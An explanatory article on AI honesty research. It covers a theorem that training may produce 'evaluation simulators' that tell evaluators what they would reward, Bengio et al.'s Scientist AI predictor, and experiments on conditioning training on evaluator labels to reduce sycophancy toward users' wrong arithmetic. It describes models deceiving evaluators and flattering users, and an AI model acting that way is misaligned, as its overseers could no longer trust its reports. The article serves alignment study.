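The requirement on observations is hard to meet, since temperature, rainfall and wind speed would rarely be enough to establish whether the sun was shining. The earlier theorem also requires that different distributions call for different policies, and that the agent's answer affects nothing except its score. A published forecast that changes what people do would violate the second condition.

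Economists have long designed rewards that make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. But such schemes have to reward honesty every time. Once deployed, a language model receives no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty has to carry over from training.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

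Real evaluators make some predictable mistakes. Suppose the developers decide to mark answers about sunshine after all, and assume the sun shone on every warm day. On a warm day of heavy rain, the model may consider sunshine unlikely, but it earns the point by answering "yes". Friedl and colleagues prove that if training contains a mistake the agent can predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Such an agent becomes an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer the evaluator would give. This is a more general form of the human simulator, since the evaluator may be a program.

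Random mistakes do less harm. If the evaluator marks one answer in ten wrongly at random and the model is 80% sure of sunshine, "yes" earns the point with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so the honest answer is still the best one.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training. It has three conditions:

- The training score rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess.
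- The evaluator is always right under the training distributions but wrong under at least one other.
- The training method is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, which means that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer most likely to be true with the goal of matching the evaluator. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same policies are best for both goals there. An agent that competently pursues the second goal under every distribution gets a perfect score in training, so an indifferent method may produce it. This agent gives the evaluator's answer even where the evaluator is wrong.

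Friedl and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent goal-misgeneralises if it gets the best possible score on the training distributions, but elsewhere competently pursues another goal and gets a very bad score by the same measure. They give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict what the engineer would say instead. The two predictions differ only for code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

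The failure is possible even though several of the paper's simplifications favour the developers. The model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so an ontology mismatch cannot arise, and the evaluator has a correct model of the world.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't give a probability of failure, so failure could be almost certain or very rare. Some experiments with real models have been encouraging. For example, the best probe in the tests by Mallen and colleagues usually matched the truth on Bob's questions, although nothing in its training required this.

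The proof covers only indifferent strategies, although the paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. A training method that favours simple networks, for instance, would fall outside the theorem, and might always find the honest agent if that agent were the simpler one. Developers would need to know this from something other than the training scores, which are the same for both agents. The penalties on size and computation time proposed in 2021 were attempts to create such a preference, but the counterexamples to them describe cases where it would favour the wrong reporter.

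Friedl and colleagues prove no results specifically about access to a model's internals. They define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to each distribution, so two networks that behave identically everywhere are the same agent, even if their internal computations differ. They mention feedback from interpretability methods only as future work.

Whether access to internals avoids the theorem depends on how the developers use that access. Suppose they train a reporter to read a target model's activations, and they score the reporter's answers against labels from the same evaluator. The reporter is then the agent in the theorem, and the activations are part of what it observes. An evaluation simulator would still get a perfect score in training, so the theorem applies unchanged.

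Developers could instead use the activations to score reporters or choose between them. The theorem does not cover this approach, because the score no longer depends only on the evaluator's best guess. But the score must still distinguish honest reporters from dishonest ones, and the Carthage experiments suggest that reconstruction scores alone do not do this reliably.

### A predictor that separates truth from assertion

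Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a different kind of training could make honesty the natural outcome. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Each statement has to describe something definite, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" or "Yoshua uttered Hello!", so "Hello!" alone does not qualify.

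Before training, a program would rewrite all the data in this form and sort it into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven results would count as facts. Nearly everything else would become a *communication act*, a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the predictor would learn from a Flat Earth Society web page only that the Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards.

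A user can then ask whether a claim is true or whether somebody would assert it. An ordinary language model learns mainly to continue text, so its training does not separate these questions. Scientist AI would treat a person's assertion as evidence to explain. Suppose there is an even chance that yesterday was sunny. A neighbour says "sunny" on 90% of sunny days and 10% of other days, while the tourist office says it on 95% of sunny days and 85% of other days. By Bayes' rule, the neighbour's report raises the probability that it was sunny to 90%, but the tourist office's report raises it only to about 53%.

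The ideal answer to a question *y* in a context *x* is the Bayesian posterior:

*P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)*

*D_n* is the data set of *n* records, and *P_0* is a prior over causal models of the world, such as one that favours models with shorter descriptions. Imitative generalisation also aims at a posterior, but it takes its prior from human judgements, whereas *P_0* is a mathematical rule that does not require people to find each explanation plausible.

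A second model, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might account for the records. If a record reports that someone claimed *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among its proposals. The predictor estimates the probability of each proposed statement and averages its answer over the possibilities. It therefore trains on judging whether claims are true, even in fields where nearly all the data are things people said.

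### What the consistency penalty can catch

The training loss must be zero if the predictor's answers match the posterior on every question, and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues state this as a requirement and give no formula for the loss. Since a posterior obeys the rules of probability, answers that contradict one another must incur a penalty. One of these rules, for a statement *z* that the Explainer suggests, is

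*Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) × Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) × Q(y | x, not z)*

where *Q* is the predictor's answer. Suppose the predictor gives heavy cloud a probability of 80%, and sunshine a probability of 10% with heavy cloud and 90% without it. Its answer about sunshine should be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26%. If it answers 90%, the explanation does not support the conclusion, and training should correct the mismatch. An explanation that merely sounds good would therefore not be enough, which addresses a weakness of explanations trained on people's ratings.

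This is the core of Bengio and colleagues' response to the latent-knowledge problem. Users would ask about hidden facts in the form reserved for facts. They would get an answer along with other statements, whose probabilities they could check against that answer.

However, consistent answers can all be wrong in the same way. A predictor might read "the sun was shining" as "people would conclude that the sun was shining", and read other statements the same way. Its probabilities could then obey every rule while describing what people believe rather than what is true. Probes trained for logical consistency had a similar problem, since Alice's opinions were as consistent as the truth.

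Bengio and colleagues reply that the data would count against such a misreading. The same statement has to fit measurements, translations, contradictions and the claims of many different sources, and a single fact about the world often explains all of these more simply than a separate account of each speaker does. This argument is persuasive where some record shows that people were mistaken, but weaker where everyone is fooled and no measurement disagrees. In those cases, the predictor has to carry over the intended meaning from cases where the evidence did separate truth from belief.

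They call this kind of generalisation an assumption and suggest testing it with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or an assertion. They report no such tests, have not trained a predictor of this kind, and do not provide a finished algorithm for rewriting the data.

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also cover Scientist AI. Ward worked on both papers, but the later one does not cite the theorem. In theory, the two papers' results can be reconciled. A loss with a single best predictor is not indifferent, because an evaluation simulator would have a positive loss wherever its answers differed from the posterior. But nobody can compute the posterior over all statements exactly, so real training would need an approximate loss. The problem the theorem describes remains if that loss cannot distinguish the simulator from the honest predictor.

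### Knowledge that never reaches words

Bengio and colleagues say their design only partly solves the latent-knowledge problem. The Explainer can reveal only what it can put into statements, and the predictor might represent things that no statement expresses. The line-breaking experiment with Claude suggests that this limitation is real for current models.

The two papers also define honesty differently. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it reports the agent's own best guess, while Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims at the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that a predictor could answer "60%" even when its hidden layers contain a correct deduction, never used, that would justify "99%". This would not violate their standard of caution, which forbids only unjustified confidence.

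Their safety argument therefore rests on showing that the predictor is unlikely to have a hidden goal, not on revealing everything it represents. Training must never reward a predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, which is what they mean by *disinterested*. The rule excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers for their effect on raters. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a separate safety program can withhold an answer that would make a specified harm more likely.

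They then bound the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

*chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

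The bound follows easily from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could damage the mental health of 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each. If one predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

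Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is only an illustration, and that the theorem does not assume independence. A human simulator's errors could be far from independent. If it interprets "this reply is harmful" as "people would notice that this reply is harmful", that one misreading could cause all 10,000 errors. Such predictors might therefore be much more common than the calculation suggests. Experiments could show that *R* is too large, but Bengio and colleagues say that experiments alone cannot prove it small.

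### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, from August 2026, starts from feedback that developers know is flawed. Each training prompt includes a label that describes the evaluator and its flaws. When the model is in use, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. The researchers argue that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback.

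In terms of the theorems, this tries to make use of the evaluation simulator, a model that has learned to give whatever answer the described evaluator would reward. Such a model is dishonest under a fallible evaluator, but it should give honest answers if the label describes a perfect one.

The first experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each training text from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and a label named the viewpoint. The researchers then gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests under a new label, "UNBIASED". The requests in each pair argued for opposite sides of an issue, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated the two sides equally well.

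In the second experiment, a user proposed an answer to a sum of two one-digit numbers, and Qwen2.5 7B had to reply that it was correct or incorrect. The label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, which corresponded to a number *s* in the reward:

| | The sum is right | The sum is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model replies "correct" | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | *s* |
| Model replies "incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

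During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, which the label showed as 33% to 100%. Afterwards the researchers set the label to 0%.

Both experiments included a version trained without labels and one trained with labels shuffled at random:

| | Even-handed pairs (Llama) | Correct verdicts on sums (Qwen) | Wrong sums accepted (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 51.5% | 47.9% |
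| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 73.8% | 21.6% |
| No further training | 82.0% | 52.6% | 47.4% |

The last column appears to be a share of all sums, since the two figures for the untrained Qwen add up to 100%. About half of the proposed answers were wrong, so the untrained model accepted about 95% of the wrong ones. Correct labels reduced this rate to about 43% on average, but the result varied a lot between runs. In six of the nine runs the model learned to respond strongly to the label, and in the other three it kept agreeing with the user.

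In the political experiment, the labels limited the damage from biased training, but the original model was still more even-handed than any trained version. The original model also refused more often, in 8.7% of responses compared with 0.5% for the model trained with correct labels. The researchers note that the writer and the judge were both Claude models, so the judge may have favoured a familiar style.

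### Whether the labels escape the impossibility result

A label adds a variable to the diagram, with arrows to both the answer and the score. When the model is used, the label takes a value that never occurred in training. A model might treat the label as a description of an evaluator and work out what that evaluator would reward. Or it might treat the label as a code for one of the evaluators from training, and respond to an unfamiliar label as it would to the nearest familiar one. Both models would get the same score in training, so the impossibility argument still applies. The method needs the first kind of generalisation, which the training score does not guarantee.

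*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* raises this objection itself. It argues that models will take the label at least partly at face value, because even a little extra information about the evaluator is useful, but it leaves the question open. It also cites earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors and copied others.

The arithmetic experiment does not distinguish between the two kinds of model. When a sum is wrong, telling the truth scores 1 and agreeing scores *s*, so the truth already scored higher in training whenever *s* was below 1, which was about half the time. A model that treated 0% like the familiar 33% would therefore also tell the truth. The version without labels had no such guidance, because *s* averaged 1 and agreeing with every wrong sum scored as much on average as rejecting it.

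A stricter test would train the model only with labels above 67%, so that agreeing always earned more than telling the truth, and then test it with the label set to 0%. The political experiment comes closer, because none of its four evaluators was even-handed. But "unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative labels, so the model may have needed only to blend styles it had already learned.

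The researchers also used correct answers, which developers would not have for latent facts. Every 50 steps during the arithmetic training, they checked the model against the correct sums at *s* = 0.25, outside the training range, and used the results to choose which version to keep.
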